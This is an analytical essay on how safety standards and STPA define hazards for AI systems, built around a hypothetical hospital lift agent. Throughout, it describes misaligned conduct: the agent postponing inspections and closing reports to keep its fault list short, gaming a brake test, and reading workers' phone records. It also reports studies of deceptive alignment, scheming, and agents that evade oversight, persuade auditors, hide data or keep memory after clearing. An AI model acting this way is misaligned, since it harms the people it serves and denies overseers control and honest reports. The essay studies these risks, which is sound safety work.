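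The draft distinguishes *qualified rights*, with which the law permits interference under certain conditions, from *absolute rights*, which nobody may limit or infringe under any circumstances. Privacy is a qualified right. Since the draft defines harm as interference, whether lawful or not, even a camera that the hospital has lawfully installed in the lift lobby can cause harm to everyone who walks past. As in Guide 51, the judgement of whether the risk is tolerable comes afterwards. The legal judgement, however, depends on more than the size of the interference. Under the EU Charter, a limit on a right needs a basis in law and must be necessary and proportionate. A ranking by severity can therefore be misleading, because it places a minor interference with no legal basis below a more serious one that may be lawful.

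Absolute rights, such as the right not to suffer inhuman or degrading treatment, are harder to fit into any scheme with a tolerable level of risk. For example, software might schedule staff checks on restrained patients in a psychiatric ward, where a missed check could leave someone tied to a bed overnight. A court might well call that degrading treatment, and no saving or convenience could justify it. But some chance of a missed check remains after every precaution, so no such software could pass if only a probability of zero were tolerable.

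The law most plausibly forbids the treatment itself, not every risk of it. A provider that has done what it can to prevent missed checks is not claiming a right to leave patients tied up. A provider whose software routinely cancelled the checks to save money could not make the same argument, because the treatment would then result from the design. Probability and severity can therefore describe the risk of accidentally violating an absolute right, but they cannot justify violating it deliberately.

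### Misuse by people and by other systems

Guide 51 attributes misuse only to human behaviour. The AI Act adds a second cause, "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems", and the draft copies it. CEN also adds notes saying that misuse can be intentional and that the human behaviour considered includes that of all types of relevant users.

The draft also slightly changes the test for misuse. It replaces Guide 51's reference to what the supplier intended with the *intended purpose*, which the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider that advertises the maintenance agent for hospitals can hardly argue later that using it in a hospital was misuse.

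The addition about other systems matters when one agent operates another. Suppose the hospital also uses a different provider's rostering agent to assign mechanics to shifts. The maintenance agent sends it messages that mark the mechanics as unavailable, and the inspections lapse. The rostering agent is now being used outside its intended purpose because of its interaction with another AI system. Its provider should have considered this misuse if it was reasonably foreseeable.

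The messages are misuse of the rostering agent, but for the maintenance agent's provider they are behaviour of its own product, which nobody has used improperly. The addition therefore protects against agents made by others more clearly than against a provider's own.

### Conduct that nobody requested

Reading the workers' phone records does not fit the draft's category of intended use or its category of misuse. The system's intended purpose is to maintain the lift, and the documentation does not mention phones. The hospital staff followed the instructions, so they did not misuse the system. The draft defines a user as a person who interacts with the system, so the agent does not count as misusing it either.

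Most of the difficulty disappears if the agent's conduct is treated as something the system does while people use it, rather than as a use. A slipping brake is treated this way, and both belong in the search for hazards and hazardous events. In the draft, people are "affected" if the system has an adverse impact on them while in use for its intended purpose, which describes the 400 workers. CEN's table of contents shows that the draft's clause on risk identification also covers the system's risk-related characteristics separately from its purpose and misuse. A tendency to collect data without being asked could be listed among those characteristics.

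The misuse clause makes assessors consider what people might do with a product, and the addition about other systems makes them consider what other machines might do with it. The definitions don't similarly prompt them to consider what the agent itself might do unasked. A provider could therefore work carefully through purpose and misuse and believe that it had covered all the conduct that matters.

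The draft has a narrower gap when nobody is using the system. Suppose the hospital ends the contract but forgets to cancel the agent's login, and the agent goes on closing fault reports. If a patient is then hurt, it is doubtful that the patient counts as "affected", because the draft's definition requires the system to be in use, properly or improperly. The note on safety likewise mentions only harm from use. Other parts of the draft cover the case. Its process applies throughout the life cycle, including decommissioning, and it defines a serious incident as one that the system directly or indirectly leads to, without requiring the system to be in use. A sensible assessor would include the forgotten login because of these parts, even though the definition of "affected" may not cover it.

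### Loss of control

The agent could close every work order for an inspection, leaving the hospital's managers unable to get the lift's brake checked. The draft does not count this loss of control over maintenance as a harm in itself, because nobody's health has suffered and the EU Charter contains no general right to control a machine. The loss of control is relevant under the draft because it can lead to an injury.

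Control over personal data is an exception. If the agent copies staff records to a place where the workers cannot have them corrected or deleted, it immediately interferes with their right to data protection, whatever happens to the records afterwards. So the answer depends on what people have lost control of and whether a right protects that control.

CEN counts the disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, as harm only when it can result in injury, ill health or interference with rights. However, a serious and irreversible disruption of the infrastructure's management is a serious incident even if nobody is hurt. If operators permanently lost control of a grid that kept running normally, that could be a serious incident but only a possible source of harm under CEN's definition.

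Losing control of an AI system could arguably count as a harm. The draft already accepts that rights can be harmed without damage, and people who cannot correct or stop a system may be unable to prevent injuries that no assessor foresaw. But people often give up control willingly, as passengers do in lifts and aeroplanes, and a definition that counted every such case would be useless. The committee would have needed a threshold, perhaps based on whether people can take control back.

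As the draft stands, loss of control can still raise the estimated risk, because the probability of harm takes into account whether the harm can be avoided or limited. If the managers cannot order an inspection, a worn brake stays in service for longer. But this affects the estimate only if the assessor has already identified a harm that could follow from the loss of control.

The measures for keeping people in control are mainly in a companion standard. The draft makes only one other document part of its own requirements, prEN 18229-1, which in the May text covers logging, transparency and human oversight. By July the committee had split these subjects into separate parts, with only logging left in part 1 and human oversight moved to part 3, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. Unless the committee updates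 the reference before publication, the risk standard will point to the wrong part for human oversight.

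## Whether an AI system's goal can be a hazard

Guide 51 defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". The definition doesn't require the source to be physical or broken. Under CEN's notes, an assessor can already list somebody's plan to break into a lift's controls as a hazard, and a goal is no less tangible than a plan. The maintenance agent's goal of a short fault list is a potential source of harm because it leads the agent to postpone inspections, which leaves in service a worn brake that can injure a patient.

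The reasoning that makes an agent's goal a hazard would also make hazards of the hospital's tight budget, the developer's deadline and gravity. If every cause of an injury counts as a hazard, calling something a hazard adds nothing to calling it a cause. An engineer needs to know whether putting "the agent's goal" on the hazard list would lead to work that nobody would otherwise do.

### Four candidates in the hospital lift

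At least four entries are plausible for the lift, and each leads to a different repair.

| Entry on the hazard list | What the engineer would do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The worn brake | Replace it, or add a second device that holds the car if the brake slips | The agent lets the new brake wear too |
| The agent's goal | Retrain the agent on a better score, then vary the circumstances to see whether it still avoids inspections | Doubt about whether the goal has changed or only the behaviour in the tests |
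| The agent's access to the fault reports | Let only a mechanic close a report | The agent still postpones inspections, so fewer faults come to light |
| The closing of a report | Block any closure that has no record of a visit | The agent still postpones inspections |

Closing a report is the weakest candidate for the hazard. It happens at a particular moment, so in Guide 51's terms it is at most a hazardous event. An engineer who lists it as the hazard will deal with the closures one by one and may never ask why they keep happening.

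Whether access is dangerous depends on the agent that has it. An agent with the goal its developer intended would use the same permission to close reports once mechanics had fixed the faults, which is the service the hospital pays for. Access is closer to what Guide 51 calls exposure, because it determines which equipment, and so which people, the agent's goal can affect.

The brake belongs on the list, and an ordinary lift assessment would find it. But suppose the agent also schedules work on the door locks and on the hospital's eleven other lifts. An assessor who has listed only the brake has no particular reason to look at those. Listing the goal as well would naturally lead the assessor to look for every inspection that tends to open new reports, including those of the door locks. The assessor would also widen the group of people exposed from those on one threshold to everyone who depends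 on equipment in the agent's charge. The other three entries would not prompt this work, so labelling the goal a hazard is useful here.

Listing both the brake and the goal has a cost, because Guide 51 asks for an estimate of the risk from each hazard. With the agent in charge, the brake causes 0.4 injuries a year, and 0.3 of them would not happen without the agent's postponements. An assessor who enters 0.4 for the brake and 0.3 for the goal, then adds up the column, gets 0.7 injuries a year from a lift that causes 0.4. The benefits of repairs overlap in the same way. Correcting the goal would prevent 0.3 injuries a year and a brake that never slipped would prevent 0.4, but doing both would still prevent only 0.4. The assessor can avoid the error by estimating each route to an injury once and noting every hazard along it. (STPA defines a hazard as a state of the whole system, which would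 make the goal one of its causes.)

### Deceptive alignment as a hazardous event

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies Guide 51's terms to safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and AI developers have recently adopted them. The paper criticises the AI versions because, it says, they mostly argue that a model is safe to release on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong with it. Aerospace engineers also test, but they argue mainly from the decisions they made throughout the design. To bring AI safety cases closer to that practice, the paper returns to hazard analysis and takes its definitions of hazard, hazardous event and risk from the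 Guide's 2014 edition.

They call it "well-established that goal misspecification is a hazard". Goal misspecification means giving a system a goal that doesn't capture what its designers meant, as the developer did by scoring the maintenance agent on open reports. They cite only one conference paper from 2024 in support, so "well-established" is probably too strong, but the claim fits the Guide's definition.

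Feakins and colleagues then ask whether a misspecified goal becomes a hazardous event only when it threatens billions of dollars in damage or some number of foreseeable deaths, or whether it is a hazard only in a superintelligent system that is *scheming* (hiding its goal while working towards it). They also ask who decides. The financial threshold comes from an influential 2024 proposal for AI safety cases, which focused on catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues leave these questions open and present them as a reason for proper risk management.

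Guide 51's definition of a hazard sets no minimum severity, so a loose floor tile qualifies, as does a reactor core. The size of the harm matters only when estimating the risk. If a maintenance agent's goal leads it to hurt a few people a decade, that goal is therefore a hazard, even if the agent is incapable of scheming. Greater capability would change the risk estimate, since a more capable system can affect more things and may be harder to catch, but it wouldn't turn a harmless goal into a hazard.

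A threshold at the identification stage would also be a mistake, because the assessor would drop a goal without estimating its effects if they looked small. An extra 0.3 injuries a year in one hospital looks small, but if a thousand hospitals run the same agent, it causes 300 extra injuries a year.

Guide 51 gives the standards committee the first choice. Feakins and colleagues point out that frontier AI lacks the established standards that engineers in other industries use to derive safety requirements. For now, developers largely make the choice.

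The paper ends with a diagram of a worked safety case. Its top-level claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Two "hazardous events" appear below that claim. One is the model's ability to help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves as its developers intend during training and testing but has a different goal, which it would pursue once the checks were gone. For each event, the paper gives controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with research results as evidence.

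Guide 51 has separate terms for a hazard and a hazardous event, so an assessor can record both that a brake was worn for months and that it slipped at a particular moment. Deceptive alignment is like the wear, because it is a standing disposition that a model can have for years without doing anything harmful. "Hazard" is therefore a better word for it than "event", and a caption in the paper's appendix does call it "a hazard".

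The distinction between a hazard and a hazardous event affects how probability is calculated over time. Suppose assessors think there is a 5 percent chance that a model is deceptively aligned. The model either has this disposition or lacks it, so if nobody retrains it and no new evidence turns up, the figure is still 5 percent in the tenth year. If 5 percent were instead the yearly chance of an event, the chance of at least one in ten years would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Yearly rates apply to the hazardous events, which are the acts of a deceptive model, such as sabotaging a test or copying itself to an outside server.

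Feakins and colleagues could reply that a model acquires the disposition at some point in training, and that acquiring it is an event. This is true, and it would direct more attention to training, which they want. But the assessor would still need a name for what the model has after that event.

The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. A long period without a certain kind of event suggests that such events are rare, but a clean test record is much weaker evidence that the disposition is absent, because a deceptively aligned model by definition behaves well under test. The paper cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent by training models to reason about safety rules before acting, and suggests that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. Those percentages measure how often models acted covertly in tests,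 so they are good evidence about events but don't show whether the training removed the disposition or made tests reveal it less often.

### Hazards as root causes

*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) proposes a narrower definition of a hazard than Guide 51's, which it calls "rather abstract". It notes that particular industries adapt the Guide's wording. ISO 26262, for instance, ties hazards in road vehicles to malfunctions. The paper borrows the idea of intended functionality from ISO 21448 and defines AI hazards as the underlying causes of a system's inability to maintain that functionality. If a program that screens CVs is meant to treat men and women alike, biased training data is an AI hazard because it can prevent equal treatment.

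They list 24 such hazards, including incorrect data labels, overfitting and poor documentation. They classify each by the stage of development or use at which it arises, by whether it is technical, socio-technical or procedural, and by whether it belongs to the software or to the wider application. None of the 24 is a goal or a form of misalignment, probably because they compiled the list for a neural network that detects a type of electrical fault in power grids and alerts a human operator. Such a network only classifies a signal and takes no series of actions that could tend towards an outcome. They describe the list as a first version and say they will extend it.

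Their closest entry to the maintenance agent's problem is "inadequate planning of performance requirements", which includes choosing a metric that does not represent the intended functionality. On this view, the hazard is the developer's training score. This has a practical advantage because the score is written down and somebody can change it, whereas an assessor has to infer a goal from behaviour.

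But the score has its own causes. The developer chose it because soundness is hard to measure, perhaps because the hospital would not pay for sensors. The term "root cause" does not specify how far back to trace the causes. The definition also shares a weakness with the concept of systematic failure, since under the definition the agent has no AI hazard if nobody asked for more than a short list.

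A more serious difficulty is that the score doesn't determine the goal. Suppose the developer replaces the old score with the result of a quarterly independent brake test. One agent trained on this score might learn to keep the brake sound. Another might learn to have a mechanic adjust the brake the day before each test, so that it passes even as the lining wears away. As long as an adjustment is enough to pass, both agents earn the same score. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) explains that this kind of training rewards an AI system's behavior, but the reasons for that behavior are largely unknown.

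An assessor who had listed only the score as a hazard would have checked it, found it reasonable and moved on. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, quotes IBM guidance on AI agents that allows for this case. The guidance lists "misaligned actions" as a risk that can arise from "applying learned goals inappropriately to new or unforeseen situations". Both the score and the goal are worth listing, since correcting one may not correct the other.

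### Alignment as a requirement

Some safety engineers would keep alignment separate from safety altogether. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argues that AI researchers have confused safety with meeting a specification.

Khlaaf starts from the engineering term *system requirement*, a statement of what a system must do to satisfy its stakeholders' intentions or needs. Value alignment means that a system's goals and behaviour match human values. Since intentions and needs are subjective human values, Khlaaf concludes that alignment is one type of system requirement. Safety means preventing a system from harming people, the environment or assets, and safety engineers look for harm that a system can do even while it meets its requirements. Alignment is therefore not a subset of safety. She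 warns that a company that treats alignment as part of safety can "abdicate safety" by pointing out that its system does what the company intended.

Her example is a pair of requirements for a self-driving car. The system requirement is that the car must move into the appropriate lane for an approaching turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

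Suppose the car pulls in front of another that is going 10 metres per second faster. To match speeds while braking at the permitted 2 metres per second squared, the driver behind needs a gap of 10² ÷ (2 × 2), or 25 metres, even with instant reactions. If the gap is 15 metres, the driver has to brake at 3.3 metres per second squared. The self-driving car has then broken the safety requirement by reaching the right lane, as its designers wanted.

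The maintenance agent could have a similar pair of requirements. The system requirement would be to keep the lift in sound condition. A safety requirement might be that the lift must not stay in service for more than 24 hours after a report of uneven stopping unless a mechanic has recorded an inspection. An assessor can check the safety requirement, and even enforce it with a simple timer, without knowing anything about the agent's goal.

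Khlaaf is right that an aligned system can be unsafe, but a misaligned goal is still a safety issue under her own definitions. She defines hazards as conditions that can result in a system producing harm, which describes an agent's misaligned goal well. She also counts harm from failures that arise when a system attempts to meet its intent, and learning the wrong goal is one of those failures.

Khlaaf's point that engineers derive safety requirements from a hazard and risk analysis supports the same conclusion. Somebody has to suspect that the agent might ignore a report before anyone writes the 24-hour rule. Khlaaf also writes that the design of a machine learning model determines only how it learns, "not what it will learn". If engineers never ask what the agent has learned to bring about, they can write rules only against the behaviour they happen to imagine.

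### Aligned or misaligned, safe or unsafe

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that research belongs to the field of AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Much work on alignment has that aim, so it qualifies. This doesn't contradict Khlaaf, whose definition classifies properties of systems rather than research projects. Work on alignment can belong to the field of safety even though an aligned system may not be safe.

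Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend this definition against two narrower ones. The first limits the field to catastrophes from future systems. They reject it because small and large harms often have the same causes. A language model, for example, produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data. The second makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering. They accept that research on misspecified rewards and badly generalised goals can count as hazard identification, a position close to that of Feakins and colleagues. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that an engineering definition would leave out theoretical work and other research that doesn't use engineering methods, and that harms from autonomous, agentic AI have no analogue in traditional safety engineering.

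This last claim is too strong. A mechanic paid for each closed report has a reason to close reports without looking at the lift. Lift owners routinely guard against this by having somebody else test the brake, and few of them would list the mechanic's motives as a hazard. The comparison suggests guarding against an AI system's bad goal before trying to correct it. But the comparison is limited, because an owner can change how the mechanic is paid and roughly predict the result, while the effect of a new training score is much harder to foresee. The same AI system can also be used in a thousand hospitals, far more than one mechanic could serve.

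With safety in Guide 51's sense, a system can be aligned or misaligned and, in either case, safe or unsafe.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | The hospital wants a sound lift, and the agent keeps it sound | The hospital wants the lift in service at all hours, and the agent achieves this by skipping inspections |
| Misaligned | The agent's goal is a short list, but an outside inspector tests the brake every month | The agent's goal is a short list, and nobody else checks the brake |

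An agent running a lift can be unsafe even if its goal is exactly right. It might test the brake at night, when the lift is quiet, because nobody has told it that a cleaner works at the bottom of the shaft. An alignment researcher might dispute the earlier example of an aligned but unsafe lift, arguing that the hospital also wanted its patients unhurt, so an agent that skips inspections has missed what the hospital meant. That is correct if "meant" covers everything the hospital cares about, but the agent that tests the brake has not missed what the hospital meant. Khlaaf makes the general point that a complex system built with good intentions can still do harm that nobody explored.

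The misaligned but safe lift shows why a hazard belongs on the list even when its risk is tolerable. If the hospital cancels the monthly inspections to save money, the lift becomes unsafe although the agent has not changed. If the agent's goal is on the list, with the inspections recorded as the safeguard, whoever reviews the cancellation can see why the inspections were needed.

The aligned but unsafe lift also shows that the hazard is the goal, not a mismatch with anyone's intention. An agent pursuing constant service wears out the brake just as surely as one pursuing a short list. An assessor who had entered "misalignment" as the hazard would have to remove it on learning that the hospital had asked for constant service. "Goal misspecification", the term that Feakins and colleagues use, has the same defect. To estimate the risk, an assessor needs to know what the agent's behaviour tends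 to bring about and whom that can hurt. Whose intention the behaviour departs from matters later, when deciding who has to correct it.

### The objection that AI has no goals

Listing an AI system's goal as a hazard assumes that the system has one, which some experts deny. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey, conducted in late 2025, of 272 specialists who saw one another's anonymous comments between rounds. One of the 24 risks they were asked about was AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. One participant objected that AI does harm because of the human values "imprinted into the model", not because it has goals of its own.

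Another participant replied that this takes agency in too human a sense. Even a system that only simulates language can take harmful actions that nobody intended, which the participant called pursuing a goal. The participant cited a widely shared story about a coding agent that deleted a table from a company's live database, presumably as a step in a larger job such as moving the data to a new system. The loss was perhaps a few thousand dollars. The participant wrote that the same act in a database of airline passengers would cause mayhem.

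The reply is convincing about the harm but less so about the goal, because one deleted table, like one postponed inspection, could be a mistake. A safety engineer would not need to determine whether it was one. The engineer can list "the agent can delete live tables" as a hazard and respond by removing the permission.

The objection about imprinted values also fails to rule out a goal as a hazard, because Guide 51's definition does not depend on where a source of harm came from. A worn brake is a hazard even though the wear comes from people using it.

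Attributing a goal to the maintenance agent can help an assessor predict what it will do in new situations. A sceptic could avoid the word "goal" and list only the agent's tendencies, such as postponing inspections and closing reports early. But suppose that next year the hospital plans to let the agent adjust the sensitivity of the lift's fault sensors, which the list doesn't cover. An assessor who has attributed to the agent the goal of keeping its maintenance list short will predict that it turns the sensitivity down, and can check this on a test system before the hospital grants the permission. If the agent leaves the sensors alone, the assessor has reason to doubt the attribution. Attributing a goal is justified to the extent that such predictions come true.

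One survey participant took the risk seriously without having a superintelligence in mind. They expected a growing number of narrow, "proto-agentic" systems, each optimising something specific such as profit or user engagement, with many small misalignments that do tangible damage. The maintenance agent would be a system of this kind.

### Misalignment in the EU Code and Californian law

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closer than the ISO standards to listing a goal as a hazard. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they meet the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Its Safety and Security chapter covers only the most advanced models. The chapter's drafters assumed that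 it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The maintenance agent's developer would not be among them, though the supplier of the underlying model might be.

An appendix to the chapter lists sources of systemic risk, a phrase very close to "potential source of harm". According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, these sources include a model's capabilities, such as the ability to evade human oversight, and its *propensities*, such as misalignment with human intent, lawlessness and discriminatory bias. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds a third group, *affordances*, meaning what a model's surroundings enable it to do. The chapter lists loss of control elsewhere, as one of four specified risks.

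This arrangement suits the hospital lift rather well, because the engineer doesn't have to choose a single source of risk as the hazard. The goal of a short list would be a propensity, skill at predicting which inspections will find wear would be a capability, and access to the fault reports would be an affordance. Developers who follow the Code also have to write risk scenarios, and a scenario that joins several sources into one route to harm would avoid counting the same injury twice. Feakins and colleagues instead list a capability and a disposition as separate events, which makes it harder to see that a deceptive model is far more dangerous if it can also evade oversight.

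"Misalignment with human intent" describes a mismatch, as does the phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" in Recital 110 of the EU AI Act. Neither phrase covers an agent that skips inspections because the hospital asked for constant service. "Lawlessness" might cover this case if the law requires the inspections.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, classifies outcomes rather than goals. It requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risk. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* summarises this as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, crime by an autonomous system, or loss of control. The 300 extra injuries a year in a thousand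 hospitals would happen one at a time, so they would not count as a catastrophic risk under this definition.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", which have a much lower threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists among them a loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, so a single injury could be enough. A California State Assembly analysis records that amendments to the bill narrowed certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". If a developer lost control of a model and regained it before anyone was injured, the loss of control would be a hazardous event under Guide 51 but not a reportable incident in this category.

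*California's SB 53*, a summary by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, lists a model's deliberate evasion of its developer's safeguards as the one category of incident that doesn't require harm to have occurred. This is the closest the law comes to having hazards themselves reported. To distinguish deliberate evasion from a malfunction, a developer would need the same kind of test that the hospital needs to find out its agent's goal.

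## Treating the hazard as a state of the whole system

The hospital lift had four plausible entries for its hazard list because Guide 51 defines a hazard as a source of harm, and an injury usually has several sources. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, instead defines a hazard as a state of the whole system. Engineers who use her definition first describe the state they want to prevent. They then treat the brake, the agent's goal and anything else that could produce that state as causes.

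The definition comes from STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), Leveson's account of why accidents happen. STPA is the hazard analysis method based on STAMP.

### Accidents in which nothing broke

Many older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures. In an example from the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, and the pressure eventually bursts the tank. Engineers can estimate the probability of each link and put barriers between the links.

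The handbook also describes losses in which no component failed. Ferries in Washington state once came to a standstill because rental cars could not drive off them. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off, as they did during the crossing. The device and the ferries both worked as designed, so an engineer who tested them separately would have found nothing wrong.

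STAMP treats such cases as problems of control, and Thomas (2019) sums up the model as "Accidents are caused by inadequate control". A *controller* (a person, a program or an organisation) acts on something to keep it within safe limits and receives *feedback* about the result. Control can be inadequate because a part breaks, but also because the controller has the wrong information, acts too late or does not know about a limit.

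Leveson claims that in every comparison STPA has found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. She developed the method, and the handbook leaves out most references, so the claim deserves some caution. The most persuasive part of it is that in some cases where the analysts did not know the system had already had an accident, only STPA found the cause.

### Source, state or event

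Leveson, quoted in Thomas (2013), defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that "will lead to an accident (loss)" if conditions around the system are bad enough. For the hospital lift, the hazard could be the car leaving a floor with its doors open, and the bad condition would be a bed in the doorway.

Almost anything can lead to a loss in bad enough conditions, so the definition needs a limit. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adopts the handbook's requirement that a hazard be a state to be prevented. ISO's lift standard counts a moving lift car as a hazard, but this requirement excludes it because the hospital bought the lift so that the car would move.

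The OECD uses a third definition. Its report *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI hazard as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to an AI incident, where harm occurs. Near misses therefore count as AI hazards.

The OECD report's full definition of a hazard is broader than the version in its summary, which is shortened to "an event". In a note, the report also counts elements of a system's design, training and operating context as hazards, which could cover a misaligned goal. The emphasis on events suits the OECD's aim of a common framework for reporting incidents, since people can report and count events more easily than dispositions.

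| In the hospital lift | Guide 51 | STPA | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's goal of a short fault list | hazard | cause | arguably an AI hazard, as an element of design or training |
| The worn brake that the agent leaves in service | hazard | cause | AI hazard, as a circumstance |
| The car leaves the floor with its doors open, and nobody is hurt | hazardous event | hazard | AI hazard, as a near miss |
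| The same event injures a patient | harm | loss | AI incident |

These differences affect any count of hazards. With the maintenance agent in charge, the brake slips about eight times in ten years, and four of those slips injure someone. An OECD database would contain four AI incidents and four near misses, with each near miss counted as an AI hazard. An STPA team would list one hazard for the whole period, while a Guide 51 assessor would list at least two, the brake and the goal. More entries in the OECD database could mean that the lift is getting worse, whereas a longer Guide 51 list could simply mean that the assessor has looked harder.

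### The maintenance agent, step by step

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, divide STPA into four steps.

Analysts begin with the *losses*, meaning any outcomes that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. The handbook's examples, which the Eclipse Foundation reproduces, range from loss of life to loss of customer satisfaction. Losses are a much wider category than harm in Guide 51, which would probably not include the stranded rental cars. For the hospital lift, it is enough to consider one loss, an injury to a person. The hazard is that the lift car leaves a floor with its doors open, and the corresponding *constraint* is that it must not do so.

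The second step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get. The hospital's managers give the agent its instructions and permissions, and the agent books mechanics, who maintain the brake. Porters report faults to the agent, which sends its fault list to the managers. The diagram already shows that almost everything the managers learn about the brake reaches them through the agent, which is a weakness.

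Next, analysts take each action that a controller can perform and look for ways in which it could lead to the hazard. STPA calls these *unsafe control actions*, and they come in four types:

- Leaving the action out. The agent doesn't book an inspection although the brake is due for one.
- Performing it when it is dangerous. The agent puts the lift back into service with the fault still there.
- Performing it at the wrong time. The agent books the inspection three weeks after a porter reports uneven stopping.
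- Performing it for too long or too short a time. The agent closes the lift for repairs but reopens it before the mechanic has finished.

The last step is to identify *loss scenarios*, which explain why each of these might happen. The inspection might never take place because the agent had the porter's report but postponed the visit, since an inspection would probably lengthen the fault list. The porter may also have named the wrong lift, or the agent may have booked the visit with a mechanic who no longer works there. Even if the visit takes place, oil on the lining might make the brake slip again after the mechanic adjusts it.

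Of these explanations, only the first includes the agent's goal, as a reason the agent acts unsafely on correct information. The goal appears again when analysts ask why the managers do not step in. In STPA, a controller's *process model* is its picture of what it controls. The managers' picture is wrong because they take a short list as evidence of a sound lift. Barrett and colleagues put unintended AI goals in the same two places. In their general table of causes, the hazard is simply that the system does not meet some safety constraint.

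An assessor who uses STPA therefore doesn't need to call the goal a hazard. This avoids the double counting that arose when the brake and the goal each had a risk estimate. There is one hazard, which occurs 0.8 times a year, and the brake and the goal both help explain it. The entry would also stay the same if the agent turned out to be pursuing constant service rather than a short list.

The argument for listing the goal was that it leads the assessor to the door locks and the hospital's other lifts. The control structure in STPA can also lead there, because the analysts have to examine every action the agent can take, including scheduling work on the door locks. But the analysts could still miss the goal. Someone who had never heard of misaligned AI might explain the postponed inspections as a scheduling bug and stop there. Barrett and colleagues intend their table to prompt analysts at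 this step, with entries for deception and for goals that differ from the intended ones.

### Three applications to advanced AI

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The scenario comes from an earlier sketch of a safety case for *AI control*, the use of safeguards meant to work even if a model is scheming. Carlucci and colleagues analysed a coding agent at a generic AI developer, which they reconstructed from public documents. Barrett and colleagues tried out their table on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chats and flags bomb threats.

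| | Mylius | Barrett and colleagues | Carlucci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | 6, one followed through: loss of intellectual property | 1: a bomb explodes in a crowded area | 6, with a focus on intellectual property and human control |
| Hazards | 18, one followed through: the agent sends sensitive data outside | 1: a bomb threat that nobody has identified | 8, such as safeguards that do not match the model's capabilities |
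| Scenarios | 4 examples | 13 | about 250, grouped into 35 types |
| Comparison | the earlier safety case sketch | none | two other systems methods |

All twelve losses in the studies of AI companies are losses to the company, including lost revenue and damage to its reputation, but not injury to anyone outside it. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately limited the losses this way to keep the system's boundary clear, and they treat society as a separate, higher-level stakeholder. Still, this choice brings back the problem with objective-based risk. The contractor that runs the hospital's maintenance agent could carry out a flawless STPA with late-repair penalties as its only loss. Guide 51 prevents this by specifying what counts as harm.

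The freedom to choose which losses to count also has an advantage. It lets Carlucci and colleagues list the loss of human control over a company's infrastructure or code as a loss in its own right, although CEN's draft standard does not recognise it as a harm.

Mylius contrasts the STPA definition with older methods, in which the source of harm is usually a broken part. Guide 51 does not limit the source of harm to broken parts. Mylius's four hazards are closer to acts of one component than to states of a system: the agent sends data outside, sets up unauthorised channels, hides data in ordinary-looking output or creates weaknesses in the code. The eight hazards in the 2026 study fit the STPA definition better. For example, the agent has more permissions than its task needs, or it works faster than the people overseeing it can intervene. None of the eight refers to the agent's goal.

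The agent's goals and tendencies are instead among the causes, of which there are many others. In one of Mylius's four scenarios, commercial pressure delays a shutdown, and in another a bug stops the company from clearing the agent's memory. The other two depend more on the agent's behaviour. In one, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve suspicious work, and in the other it stores information where it can find it after its memory has been cleared.

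The 35 types in the 2026 study cover all four kinds of explanation in the lift example. Ten concern a controller that acts unsafely on correct information, and nine concern faulty feedback. In seven, the right command does not arrive, and in the other nine it arrives but does not have the intended effect. One of the first ten is a learned tendency to finish the task instead of obeying a stop signal. Most of the 35 could happen even if the agent's goal were exactly right, because they involve problems such as slow approvals, overconfident reviewers and broken connections.

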